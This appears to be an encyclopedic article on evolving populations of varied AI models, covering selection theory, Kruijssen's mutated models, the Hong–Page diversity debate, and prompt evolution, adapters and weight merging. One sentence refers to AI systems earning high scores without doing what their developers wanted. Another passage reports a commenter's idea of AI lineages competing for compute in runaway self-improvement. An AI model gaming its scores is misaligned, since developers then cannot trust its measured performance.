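# Evolving populations of varied AI systems instead of copying one best design

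## Copies, variants and selection: the basic ideas

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually train a model they judge better than the alternatives and run as many copies of it as users need. They could instead keep a population of varied AI systems, score them, and build the next systems from the ones that did well. This approach takes its vocabulary from evolutionary biology and much of its technique from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that began in the late 1950s. It applies to any kind of AI system, but most current interest is in language models.

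### How one language model comes to run as thousands of copies

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It uses a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. This error is close to zero when *p* is close to one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

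The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it. Fine-tuning changes the same weights through further, usually much shorter, training on chosen material, such as answers that people wrote as examples, ratings of which of two answers is better, and programming problems that a computer can check. When fine-tuning ends, the developer freezes the weights, which are in effect a large file.

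Training is the expensive part, and the developer pays for it once. After that, any number of servers can load the same file of weights, and each server can handle many conversations at a time. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. A *copy* is an AI instance with the same weights, code and standing instructions as another. Standing instructions are the text that a developer places before every conversation to set the model's role and rules. Two copies can still answer the same question differently, because the software usually draws each token at random according to the network's probabilities.

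A *variant* differs from its relatives in something it can pass on: weights, code, instructions, memory or tools. An instance that keeps notes that later instances read has become a variant, even if its weights match the other instances' weights. A *population* is the set of variants that a developer keeps and compares at one time. A *generation* is one round of making variants, scoring them and choosing among them. *Mutation* is a random or deliberate change to a single parent. *Recombination* makes a new variant from two or more parents, which for language models often means merging their weights. A *lineage* is the line of descent from a variant's ancestors to the variant.

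### Three conditions for evolution by selection

A set of variants does not evolve merely because its members differ. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations, or, in Lewontin's words, "fitness is heritable".

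The population changes as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he explicitly allowed cultural as well as genetic inheritance, so his conditions do not rule out software. They also do not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in a surplus of broth and one divides faster, selection occurs because the faster strain's share of the total keeps growing.

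*Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, quotes Lewontin's 1985 version, which requires variation to be partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents. The 1970 wording is more useful for AI systems, because a variant can inherit a great deal from its parent without inheriting any of what earned the parent its score.

*Fitness* is how strongly a variant's traits are represented in later generations, and it depends on the surroundings. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a molecule that can serve as a template for its own replication. With a chemical that inhibits replication, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. In a designed system, fitness usually depends on a test score, so a developer who changes the test changes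 which variants are fit.

Copies of one AI model can meet two of the three conditions, variation and selection, without meeting the third, inheritance. If a thousand copies work on the same hard problem and each has a 3 per cent chance of solving it, about thirty will succeed. Their answers vary, and someone can pick out the successful ones. But a thousand new copies of a successful instance will again produce about thirty solutions, because that instance had the same weights as the rest and was just luckier. If the developer fine-tunes the model on the thirty solutions, or stores them where later instances can read them, later instances can inherit what the successful ones found, and the result is a variant.

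A company's successive model releases are harder to classify as an evolving population. They differ from one another, but over time rather than side by side. Each release also inherits from earlier ones, because engineers reuse code, data, methods and sometimes weights. But the releases mostly don't differ in how many successors they leave. If version 3 replaces version 2 and version 4 replaces version 3, each version has exactly one successor and none out-reproduces another. The improvement comes from the engineers' decisions about what to change.

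Selection may still act at another level, such as among trial runs that a company never releases, or among companies whose revenue determines whether they can afford another round of training. Most of Lewontin's paper is about such levels of selection, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. In one mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus*, an abnormal particle displaces the normal one inside the cell, but a fungus left with only the abnormal kind dies.

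A developer might fine-tune a model in twenty different ways, test the results and use the best five as starting points for another round. This process meets all three conditions, because the variants differ, the offspring start from their parents' weights, and the test determines which variants have offspring. The developer has the least control over how heritable fitness is. If a variant came first because it was lucky on a short test, its offspring will be no better than the other variants' offspring.

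### One generation with eight variants

Suppose a developer has eight variants of a programming assistant, A to H, and scores each out of 100 on a test. The developer ranks the eight, drops the bottom half, and produces one mutated offspring from each of the remaining four. The four parents and their four offspring make up the next population. The scores below are invented.

| Variant | Score | Outcome | Offspring | Offspring's score |
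|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | parent | A2 | 69 |
| B | 66 | parent | B2 | 74 |
| C | 64 | parent | C2 | 51 |
| D | 62 | parent | D2 | 63 |
| E | 58 | dropped | – | – |
| F | 55 | dropped | – | – |
| G | 48 | dropped | – | – |
| H | 40 | dropped | – | – |

The average score rose from 58 in the original eight to 65 in the new eight, and the best score rose from 71 to 74. On average, mutation slightly lowered scores, from 65.75 for the parents to 64.25 for their offspring. Most of the rise in the average came from dropping the bottom half, and the new best score came from a single lucky mutation in B's line.

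The same figures show how heritable the score was. The four parents averaged 7.75 points above the original population, and their offspring averaged 6.25 points above it, so the offspring inherited about 81 per cent of the parents' advantage. If the offspring had averaged 58, the original average, the parents' advantage would have been only luck.

Score and fitness are different quantities here. A scored nine points more than D, but each survived and left one offspring, so their fitness was equal in this round. The difference in score matters one round later, when the top four are B2, A, A2 and B, all from A's line or B's. Two rounds of selection have removed six of the eight original lines. If F was the only variant that could repair a damaged database, that ability was lost in the first round, because F's overall score was 55.

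The rules are slightly simplified from an experiment on far simpler systems, called finite-state machines, in Fogel, Angeline and Fogel's *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*. A finite-state machine reads a symbol, moves from one internal state to another by fixed rules and outputs a symbol. The researchers evolved a population of 100 machines for 750 generations and scored them on predicting a repeating string of ones and zeros. They ranked each machine by how many randomly chosen rivals it equalled or beat, and the top half became parents. Averaged over 50 trials with a twelve-digit pattern, the best machine's score climbed towards 100 per cent. In two versions, each part of a machine carried a heritable number that governed how likely mutation was to alter it. Both versions seemed to improve faster than the one without these numbers, but the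 researchers warned against reading much into their significance tests because results from one generation to the next were not independent.

Other rules are possible. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, describe a general loop of variation, evaluation and selection and leave the details to the designer. Parents may compete with their offspring for a place in the population, as they do above, or the offspring may replace them automatically. Variation may come from mutation, recombination or both.

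### From Turing's child machine to competing lineages

The comparison between building AI and evolution is about as old as the field. Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game and estimated that sixty programmers might write a program able to play it in fifty years. He remarked that a faster method seemed desirable, and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind, which a teacher would then educate. Nobody would get this child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the child machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

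Turing expected this to go faster than natural evolution, which he thought was a slow way to measure advantages. An experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a mutation to fix it, instead of waiting for a random one. Turing still saw a use for chance, because many different forms of behaviour would probably satisfy the teacher. When a search has many acceptable answers, random trial can do better than a systematic sweep, which may spend a long time in a region that contains none.

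Turing described a succession of single machines, and the first experiments worked in much the same way. The American engineer Lawrence Fogel began work on what he named evolutionary programming in 1960, according to *Lawrence J. Fogel*, an entry in ETHW, an online history of engineering. In *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965) took one finite-state machine, mutated it at random to produce an offspring, and ran both on the record of past events. The higher scorer became the next parent. Their aim was artificial intelligence, on the theory that a machine able to predict its surroundings could act sensibly in them. The wider field stayed obscure for almost three decades, which Bäck and colleagues attribute mainly to weak computers and partly to flaws in the early methods. By the time it grew, its main use was optimisation, the search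 for good settings in engineering and similar problems.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, revived the larger ambition of producing general AI with an algorithm that learns to generate it. He contrasted this with the "manual" path, in which researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one and then somehow fit them together. An AI-generating algorithm would have to search for network architectures, learning methods, and the environments and tasks on which to train. Clune's main evidence was natural evolution, a very simple process that produced the human mind. He called it the only approach certain to work, because it already has, but conceded that it needed an "unfathomable" amount of computation. He also allowed that the search need not be evolutionary, so his proposal only partly overlaps with the population approach.

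Clune predicted that AI-generating algorithms would yield a much wider range of minds than the manual path, which human imagination limits. He also predicted that a range of minds might speed up scientific discovery more than a single general AI would. He was less confident than Turing about the experimenter's judgment. Borrowing an example from Stanley and Lehman, he pointed out that nobody could breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium would fail, so there would be no differences in score to select on. For very ambitious goals, he thought selecting by score could do worse than that and steer the search into a dead end.

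Clune thought his path was more likely than not to reach general AI first, though with "high uncertainty". The large language models that have since come to dominate the field fit neither path well. People designed their architecture by hand, as on the manual path, but a single training process on human text produced abilities that researchers on that path would have had to assemble piece by piece.

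This informal proposal appears in a reader's comment under an essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The discussion there is about feedback loops in which AI systems build better AI systems, and whether the generations could shorten quickly enough to cause runaway progress (if each takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time). The commenter objects to the picture of one model that trains its successor, which trains the next, and would rather consider a population of models that split into lineages, diversify and recombine. The lineages would compete for computing time, so models that make better improvements would get to run more experiments, and models that fail to improve would lose their share and die out. The commenter reasons that a single lineage might reach a limit, but some members of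 a varied population probably have higher limits than others, so the best could keep improving after most had stalled.

The commenter offers no experiment or calculation, and claims only that such a system "may grow faster and saturate later". The comment has lineages both separating into species and recombining, which is awkward because species are usually defined as groups that no longer interbreed. But the scheme does meet Lewontin's three conditions if a lineage's ability to improve passes to its descendants. It also adds scarcity, which Lewontin found unnecessary, because a lineage's fitness here is largely its share of limited computing time. The commenter does not say who would allocate that time. A developer could allocate it using a score of the developer's choosing, or the lineages could compete for it.

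## The argument for many variants over one best design

The commenter who wrote under the Forethought essay guessed that competing lineages would eventually overtake a single line of models. That guess is one instance of a broader argument for keeping many variants, which has four premises:

1. No design is best for every task and every future condition.
2. Developers cannot tell in advance which design will be best later.
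3. Variants are cheap to make and to keep.
4. Developers can measure success well enough to choose among variants.

The conclusion is that a population of variants will outperform copies of today's best design.

The premises don't quite guarantee this. All four could hold even if conditions change only once in fifty years, or if the developer can train a suitable replacement within a week of each change. Copies of the best design would then do about as well as a population, at lower cost. "Cheap" in premise 3 therefore has to mean cheap relative to the variants' expected benefit, which depends on how often conditions change, how much better some variant would then be, and how long the developer would otherwise take to catch up. The population must also contain a variant that suits the new conditions, which none of the premises ensures.

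Comparisons of specialist and generalist systems are relevant to premise 1. Cases where systems earned high scores without doing what their developers wanted are relevant to premise 4. Premises 2 and 3 are in tension, because the less developers can foresee, the more variants they need to keep.

### What a developer gains by copying

Copying a model spreads the cost of training it. Suppose training a model costs $100 million. If the developer runs 100,000 copies of one model, training costs $1,000 per copy. If it instead trains ten models from scratch and runs 10,000 copies of each, training costs $10,000 per copy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that, because the cost is spread over thousands of copies, a company could sensibly give one model far deeper expertise than it would ever pay for in a single worker. A developer could also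 spend the budget for ten variants on one model, so a population of ten has to beat a single design with ten times the training budget of each variant.

Testing is also simpler with copies of a single design. What a developer learns about one copy's tendencies holds for all the others, whereas ten variants need ten sets of tests, plus 45 more to learn how each pair behaves together. When engineers repair a fault, they can load the repaired file on every server, but the same repair may not work on a variant with different weights.

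Copies can also share what they learn. Patel imagines a company run by an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, in which copies of that AI replace 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. A central model would learn from all the copies, much as Tesla's driving software can learn from the records of millions of drivers. The lessons would reach it through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. Until the developer passes a lesson on to the other copies, the copy that learned it differs from them and is, strictly speaking, a variant.

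Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a related economy whose workers are emulations, computer models of particular human brains. Employers there have little reason to hire the second-best candidate when they can copy the best one, so copies of a few outstanding people do most of the work.

Patel was only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work. The essay concerns future systems that can do basically anything a human can, and it makes a weaker case for uniformity than it first appears to. Patel expects the central model to produce specialised versions of itself, and expects companies to copy whole teams whose members have complementary skills. He calls the ability to evolve the most profound difference between AI firms and human ones. He draws on the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over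 every market. Branwen answered that corporations vary and undergo selection but can't replicate themselves, because they consist of people. In Lewontin's terms, they lack reliable inheritance, which software that copies exactly would provide.

A population of varied systems also requires copying, so the disagreement is about how many different designs to copy. If there is only one design, every copy shares any faults it has.

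### When a spare variant is worth its upkeep

Suppose the best current design scores 90 on the work that matters, but would score 50 after some change in conditions, such as a new set of programming tools. The developer also has a variant that would score 75 after the change. If the change comes, the variant gains the developer 75 − 50 = 25 points, so its expected value is 25*p*, where *p* is the probability of the change. If keeping the variant takes resources equivalent to *c* points, it is worth keeping when 25*p* exceeds *c*. The change has to be more than 8 per cent likely if *c* is 2, and more than 20 per cent likely if *c* is 5.

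The formula doesn't include the variant's present score, so a variant that scores 60 today is as good a spare as one that scores 85, provided it stays in storage. (It may also be worth keeping as an ancestor of better variants, but that is a separate reason.) The present score does matter if the developer has to use the variant to keep it up to date. If a variant that scores 70 handles a tenth of the work that would otherwise go to a design that scores 90, the average score falls by 2 points, before counting any other upkeep.

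The formula also assumes that, without the spare, the developer's score would stay at 50. In practice the developer would start repairs. If repairs bring the old design up to 75 after a tenth of the period, the spare is useful for only that tenth, and its expected value falls from 25*p* to 2.5*p*. At an upkeep of 2 points, the spare would then be worth keeping only if the change were more than 80 per cent likely. Spares are therefore much less useful to a developer who can retrain quickly.

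Finally, the example assumes that the developer knows which variant to keep. Suppose that each variant has a one in five chance of being the kind that scores 75 after the change, independently of the others, and that the change is 30 per cent likely. The first variant is then worth 25 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.5 points. The second helps only if the first doesn't, so it adds 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 points, and each further variant adds 20 per cent less than the one before. If upkeep is half a point per variant, the developer should keep five, because a sixth would add slightly less than its upkeep. If each variant's chance were one in a hundred, the first would be worth only 0.075 points, and the developer should keep none. The independence assumption is generous, since variants of the same model may well share its weaknesses.

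### How much developers can foresee

Premise 2 is easy to accept if it means only that developers sometimes misjudge what will matter. For instance, large language models did not fit neatly into either of Clune's two paths to general AI.

But "cannot tell in advance" is a stronger claim, and many changes give some warning. A developer may hear about a new version of a programming language months before its release and can train a model for it. Gradual changes in what users ask for will show up in request logs. In such cases, forecasting the change and fine-tuning a model may work better than keeping a collection of spare variants.

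The argument is also weak if developers know nothing about the future, because they would have no idea which variants to keep, and each one would have a tiny chance of being useful. It is strongest between these extremes, when developers know roughly how large the changes will be but not which way they will go.

### Kruijssen's mutated models

*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (Kruijssen, 2026) analyses this intermediate case mathematically. At each time step, a model receives inputs and predicts a number. The true relation between the inputs and that number stays fixed for a while and then jumps, on average λ times per step. Kruijssen assumes that the size and direction of each jump are independent of everything observed before it, so premise 2 holds by construction and the paper doesn't test it.

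His measure of failure is *regret*. At each step, this is the difference between the model's expected loss and the lowest expected loss that any model of its type could have had at that moment. Adding up the differences gives the total regret. The paper proves four theorems, all of which assume that the loss has an upper limit:

1. In an unchanging environment, a model trained on more and more data approaches the lowest expected loss available to models of its type. Random changes to its parameters can then only make it worse on average.
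2. In an environment that jumps, a single model that learns from past data accumulates regret at least in proportion to time, however often it retrains. Over *T* steps the expected regret is at least ρ′λ*T*, minus a constant, where ρ′ is the average regret that each jump causes.
3. Such a model still makes the best possible use of past data, once enough data has accumulated since the last jump. Its loss at the next jump comes from missing information and not from poor training.
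4. Suppose the developer keeps the original model and adds *N* randomly mutated ones. Just after a jump, the best member of this group has a lower expected loss than the original alone. Its excess over the lowest possible loss shrinks towards zero as *N* goes to infinity.

For the fourth theorem, Kruijssen assumes that mutations can carry a model arbitrarily close to any point, so each mutated model has some probability *q* of landing near the new optimum. The probability that at least one of *N* independent models does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, which approaches one as *N* grows. Because the original stays in the group, the group's best member is never worse than the original.

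But the theorem is about whichever member turns out best, which nobody knows in advance. A user who needs a single prediction has to choose or combine members based on their past results. Doing so is itself a way of learning from past data, so it faces the same limit as a single model. At the moment of an unforeseeable jump, it can't on average beat the best prediction that past data allow. The benefit has to come afterwards, when the user can see from the results which member was lucky. For any finite *N*, Kruijssen's bound on the best member's regret still grows in proportion to time, only more slowly, although he describes the group as breaking the linear bound.

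The simulations use much simpler models than neural networks. Each model multiplies three inputs by coefficients and adds a constant, so it has four numbers to learn. Kruijssen trained 32 of them with different settings, made a copy of each, and let random changes to the copies' coefficients accumulate over 1,000 steps. The environment changed abruptly 88 times. In 88 per cent of steps, the mutated models did worse on average than the originals, but the best mutated model beat the best original at 70 of the 88 abrupt changes. This is the basis for the claim that mutated groups win about 80 per cent of the time after a change.

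This result is weaker evidence about change than it looks, because Kruijssen identified each winner after seeing the answer. Across all 1,000 steps, most of which had no jump, the best mutated model won 82 per cent of the time, so the jumps made no visible difference to its success rate. If 32 guesses are widely scattered, the nearest one is likely to be close to the answer whether or not anything has just changed. Luck clearly played a part, because at 69 per cent of the jumps the best mutated model had a smaller error than would be expected even of a perfect model, given the random noise in the answers, compared with 35 per cent for the best original.

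The combined prediction is a better test because it doesn't require knowing the winner. Kruijssen took a weighted average of each group's predictions, giving more weight to models that had recently done well. The mutated group's average had a lower loss, by 0.277 on a logarithmic scale with a standard error of 0.032. In runs with 2 to 128 models, the mutated group's loss at jumps fell as the group grew, while the original group's stayed roughly constant.

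However, the original models were handicapped by retraining at every step on the whole history, including data from before many earlier jumps. When Kruijssen illustrated his second theorem, he trained a single model on only the latest 40 steps to avoid distortion from stale data, but he didn't compare a model trained that way with the mutated group. Some of the group's lead may therefore come from correcting for stale data, which a developer could also do by discarding that data.

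The advantage also depended on the mutation rate, and peaked when the mutated models drifted about as fast as the environment. Slower mutation did no harm, but much faster mutation overshot the target and made the group worse than the originals. A developer who doesn't know how fast conditions are changing would have to find the right rate by trial. Kruijssen sketches a controller that would do this by running three subgroups at different mutation rates, but leaves testing it to a later paper.

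In these simulations, mutations persist within each model, and models with good results have more influence over the average. Despite the title, no model reproduces or dies out. The experiment therefore supports keeping a varied group of models more directly than it supports breeding such a group.

Kruijssen also has a stake in the result. According to a press release from Allora Labs (2026), he is the company's chief scientist, and he founded and leads *Allora Decentralized Intelligence*, the journal that published the paper on 2 September 2026. The company is the main developer of the Allora Network, which combines predictions from many independent models and already uses performance-based weighting of the kind in the paper. Kruijssen proposes adding mutation to such networks. His ties to the company are a reason for someone else to repeat the simulations with a stronger baseline, though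 they don't make the proofs wrong.

### What variants cost

Altering four coefficients costs almost nothing, so Kruijssen's experiments were a weak test of premise 3. A language model has billions of weights, but making and storing variants can still be fairly cheap because the developer can fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one. If each round of fine-tuning costs 1 per cent as much as the original training (another invented figure), twenty variants add a fifth to the training cost. Kruijssen suggests an even cheaper method, in which each variant is a small set of extra weights attached to a shared base model. He leaves open whether such limited changes would cover the directions in which conditions actually change.

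The number of variants could be a bigger problem than the price of each. Suppose a random change has a one in two chance of bringing any given coefficient close enough to its new best value. With four coefficients, one model in 16 would have all of them close enough. With twenty, about one in a million would. Kruijssen acknowledges that the number of models required could grow exponentially. He hopes that large models are sensitive to changes in relatively few directions, as some earlier research suggests, so that mutation could focus on those. His experiments don't test this. A developer can also avoid the problem by choosing changes deliberately, for example by fine-tuning on data from a likely new use, but that requires some idea of what is coming, which developers don't have according to premise 2.

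Combining the predictions of 32 models also requires running all 32 on every question. For language models of a fixed size, this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as running one. Leaving the variants in storage avoids most of that computation, but then the developer has to test them periodically to learn how they would do on current work. Each variant that might go into service also needs its own safety tests and repairs, work that copying one design avoids repeating.

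Premise 3 is therefore fairly plausible if we only make and store a modest number of variants. It is much less plausible if we run them all at once, or keep enough random ones to cover every possible change.

### Hong, Page and the value of a mixed group

A varied group might beat copies of the best performer even if conditions never change, because its members can help one another. Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known formal argument for this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They found that a team picked at random from a diverse population did better than a team of the best individual performers. Diversity here means differences in how solvers represent a problem and search for an answer, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age (University of Michigan, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*).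 Page's explanation was that the best solvers tend to think alike, so a group of them may gain little from extra members.

Their theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions, one of which is best. A problem solver is a rule that starts from any solution and stops at one at least as good. Solvers work in relay, each starting where another stopped. The theorem assumes that:

- every solver sometimes stops short of the best solution;
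- at every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on;
- one solver has the highest average result.

Under these assumptions, there is a group size at which a random group beats an equally large group of the top performers from a bigger random draw.

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, explains the proof using a die whose six faces stand for six kinds of solver. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce every kind at least once, and a group with all six kinds always reaches the best solution. After 10,000 throws, the top fifty solvers are almost certainly all copies of the best kind, so they all get stuck in the same places. Thompson, a mathematician, concludes that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She also gives a counterexample in which solvers can move back and forth between two equally good solutions without reaching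 the best one. Adding the condition that no two solutions have the same value repairs the theorem.

Thompson thought the theorem couldn't guide hiring mainly because job applicants, unlike algorithms, can't be cloned. This part of her objection is much weaker for AI developers, who can choose between a mixed group and fifty copies of the best system. But the theorem assumes that fifty copies achieve no more than one, which is false of language models because one copy may solve a problem that another has just failed. A mixed group of language models therefore has to beat many attempts by the best model, which is harder than beating one. The theorem also assumes that some member of the group can always make progress, but a developer with a hard problem would need to find out whether that is true.

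Hong and Page also ran a simulation. They assigned random values to 2,000 positions in a ring and had solvers search for the highest value. Each solver searched using an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, which allows 6,840 possible lists. A team of ten randomly chosen solvers did better than a team of the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result but credited it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. In her own runs, groups of ten chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

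Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defended diversity as the explanation and argued that the debate needs a clearer account of how to measure it. Thompson's own data illustrate the difficulty. The simulation's measure compares two lists position by position, so it counts the solvers 10-6-17 and 17-10-6 as completely different, even though both repeat the same three steps in the same order and differ only in where they start. A group with the maximum score may therefore not be very diverse in how it searches.

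Another reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejected Thompson's mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, but found her discussion of randomisation valuable. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models don't provide reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

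Whether many variants do better than one best design probably depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that in earlier research, diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups had to estimate a quantity, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. Kruijssen's models estimated quantities, so a mixed group would be expected to do well. Much of what developers want from language models, such as writing a difficult program, is closer to technical problem-solving.

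## How variants of an AI model are made and what they inherit

Mutating one of Kruijssen's models meant altering a few coefficients. A developer can vary a language model in more ways, some of which leave its weights unchanged. The options, from roughly the cheapest to the most expensive, are to rewrite the standing instructions, edit the code and tools around the model, attach a small set of extra weights, change all the weights, or train a new model from scratch.

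### Instructions

Standing instructions are ordinary text, so a language model can mutate them. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolved a population in which each member had two instructions for solving a type of problem and a third for rewriting the other two. The program picked two members, scored them on batches of 100 training questions, and replaced the lower scorer with a mutated copy of the higher scorer. In the standard mutation, the program sent the rewriting instruction and the old instruction to a language model and used the reply as the new instruction. Sometimes the model rewrote the rewriting instruction as well. Copies therefore inherited a way of mutating, as they did in two versions of Fogel's finite-state machines.

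Evolving the instructions left the model's weights unchanged, but scores sometimes changed a lot. On school maths problems, a Google model of the time scored 83.9 per cent with an evolved instruction and 60.5 per cent with a good handwritten method. On easier arithmetic, where handwritten instructions already reached 97.7 per cent, evolution added only two points. The evolved instruction for the school problems was little more than the word "SOLUTION", so the gain probably came from wording that happened to suit the model rather than from better advice.

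*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added recombination, in which GPT-3.5 combined two parent instructions into one. In one version, GPT-3.5 mutated only the phrases that differed between two good instructions, because the phrases they shared were probably worth keeping. A small model using instructions evolved this way scored 75.6 per cent at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 69.9 per cent when any phrase could be mutated. On 22 hard reasoning tasks, instructions from the same version beat the standard "Let's think step by step" by 3.5 points on average and by 25 at most.

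These mutations are mostly blind. In *GEPA* (2025), a language model instead analyses earlier trial runs in words and uses that analysis to revise the instruction, much as Turing expected an experimenter to do after tracing a weakness to its cause. Across six tasks, this method beat a reinforcement-learning method by 6 per cent on average and needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

A variant made by giving a model a different instruction needs almost no extra storage, so nearly all the resources it requires go to testing. The main limit is that an instruction can only draw on abilities the model's weights already provide.

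### Code and tools

Many AI systems are now agents, in which a program repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions the model outputs and gives it the results. Variants can differ in this program. One might run its own tests before submitting software, while another might have access to a search engine. A mutation is an edit to the program's code, and a language model can write the edit.

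A new tool can give a model abilities that rewording its instructions can't, such as access to today's prices. But one misplaced character can stop a program from running at all, whereas a clumsily reworded instruction usually still works to some extent. Testing also takes more computation, because a single agent task may require dozens of calls to the model.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one of the model's tables of weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The developer trains two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original table. The thin tables contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as the original table. Twenty variants can share one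 copy of the large model, each with its own adapter.

*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) compared adapters with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, trained three models with seven billion weights each on the same 1,069 maths problems in Japanese. In each cell below, the first number is the score on 250 other Japanese maths problems and the second is the average on nine tests of general Japanese.

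| Model | Original | With an adapter | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6 / 66.1 | 20.8 / 66.4 | 19.2 / 54.5 |
| WizardMath (English maths) | 18.4 / 60.1 | 43.2 / 55.9 | 33.6 / 43.4 |
| Abel (English maths) | 30.0 / 56.5 | 40.0 / 52.8 | 36.4 / 37.5 |

The adapters raised the maths scores at least as much as full fine-tuning did, and reduced general Japanese ability far less. Full fine-tuning might have done better with more data, since 1,069 examples is not many for training seven billion weights.

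The adapters changed behaviour substantially, but in a direction that the researchers had chosen and had data for. We can't infer from the experiment how random changes to an adapter would affect behaviour.

### All the weights

Fine-tuning all the weights can change a model drastically, including in ways the developer did not intend. In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned specialists from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The database specialist scored 42.4 per cent on database tasks, up from the original model's 5.3 per cent. A specialist in operating systems scored zero on the same tasks. Another model, fine-tuned to answer questions about images, scored 4.0 per cent on programming, down from the original's 67.3 per cent.

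A developer can also change the weights at random, as in a family of methods called evolution strategies, or combine the weights of existing models. Combining weights, or merging, needs no further training. It takes three steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from each parent's weights. The difference is the parent's *task vector*, which records everything that fine-tuning changed.
2. Multiply each task vector by a number that sets how much that parent contributes.
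3. Add the results to the base model's weights.

In symbols, child = base + *a*τ₁ + *b*τ₂, where τ₁ and τ₂ are the parents' task vectors.

A simplified model might have only two weights, with base values (1.0, 2.0). Fine-tuning it on maths produces one parent with weights (1.4, 2.0), so that parent's task vector is (0.4, 0). Fine-tuning it on Japanese produces the other parent, with weights (0.8, 2.6) and a task vector of (−0.2, 0.6). Adding half of each task vector to the base changes it by (0.1, 0.3), so the child's weights are (1.1, 2.3). The child gets only a quarter of the maths parent's change to the first weight, because that change was halved and the Japanese parent moved the weight the other way.

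A method called TIES-Merging reduces such conflicts. It discards each parent's smallest changes, finds whether the remaining changes to each weight are mainly increases or decreases, and averages only those in the main direction. In the example, the main direction for the first weight is up, and only one parent changed the second. The combined change is therefore (0.4, 0.6), and the child, at (1.4, 2.6), has both parents' main changes in full.

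Parents normally need a common base model. Without one, there are no shared base weights to subtract and, more importantly, the same position in two networks may have different functions. Suppose the first internal unit in one model responds to negation and the second to plurals, while in another model the two are swapped. Both models work, but averaging them gives two units that each respond weakly to both negation and plurals. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually keep their units in the same places, though Akiba and colleagues suspect that long fine-tuning can shuffle them. They also tried stacking whole layers from different models, which doesn't require a common base because it doesn't average any weights.

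### Mutation through singular values

Merging alone only blends the parents. If a developer starts with three specialist models, every descendant will be a blend of those three, even after a thousand generations. Mutation can produce models that aren't, but adding random noise to billions of weights is likely to do more harm than good.

Kuroki and colleagues used a more restricted mutation. As text passes through the network, a table of weights turns one list of numbers into another. The table is a sum of simple components, each responding to one pattern in the incoming list and adding one pattern to the outgoing list. A component's *singular value* is the strength of that response. The mutation randomly rescales the singular values without changing the patterns.

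For example, a table that triples the first number in a list of two and leaves the second unchanged has singular values of 3 and 1. Changing them to 2.7 and 1.2 makes the first number come through more weakly and the second more strongly. Adding random noise to all four entries would also mix some of each number into the other.

The full-sized table of 16.8 million weights has at most 4,096 singular values, so a search over those values has far fewer directions to cover. This eases Kruijssen's worry about how many random variants a developer would need, although 4,096 directions per table is still a lot. Kuroki and colleagues rescaled only the components of the task vector, which is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) merge models the same way in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, but they perturb the singular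 values of the merged model's complete tables.

### What evolutionary merging achieved

Akiba and colleagues merged the three models in the table above to make one that could solve maths problems in Japanese. They used TIES-Merging and a related method that randomly drops some of each parent's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. Each merging recipe had two numbers per parent, for how much the parent contributed and what share of its changes to keep. An evolutionary algorithm tried 1,000 recipes and scored each on the 1,069 training problems.

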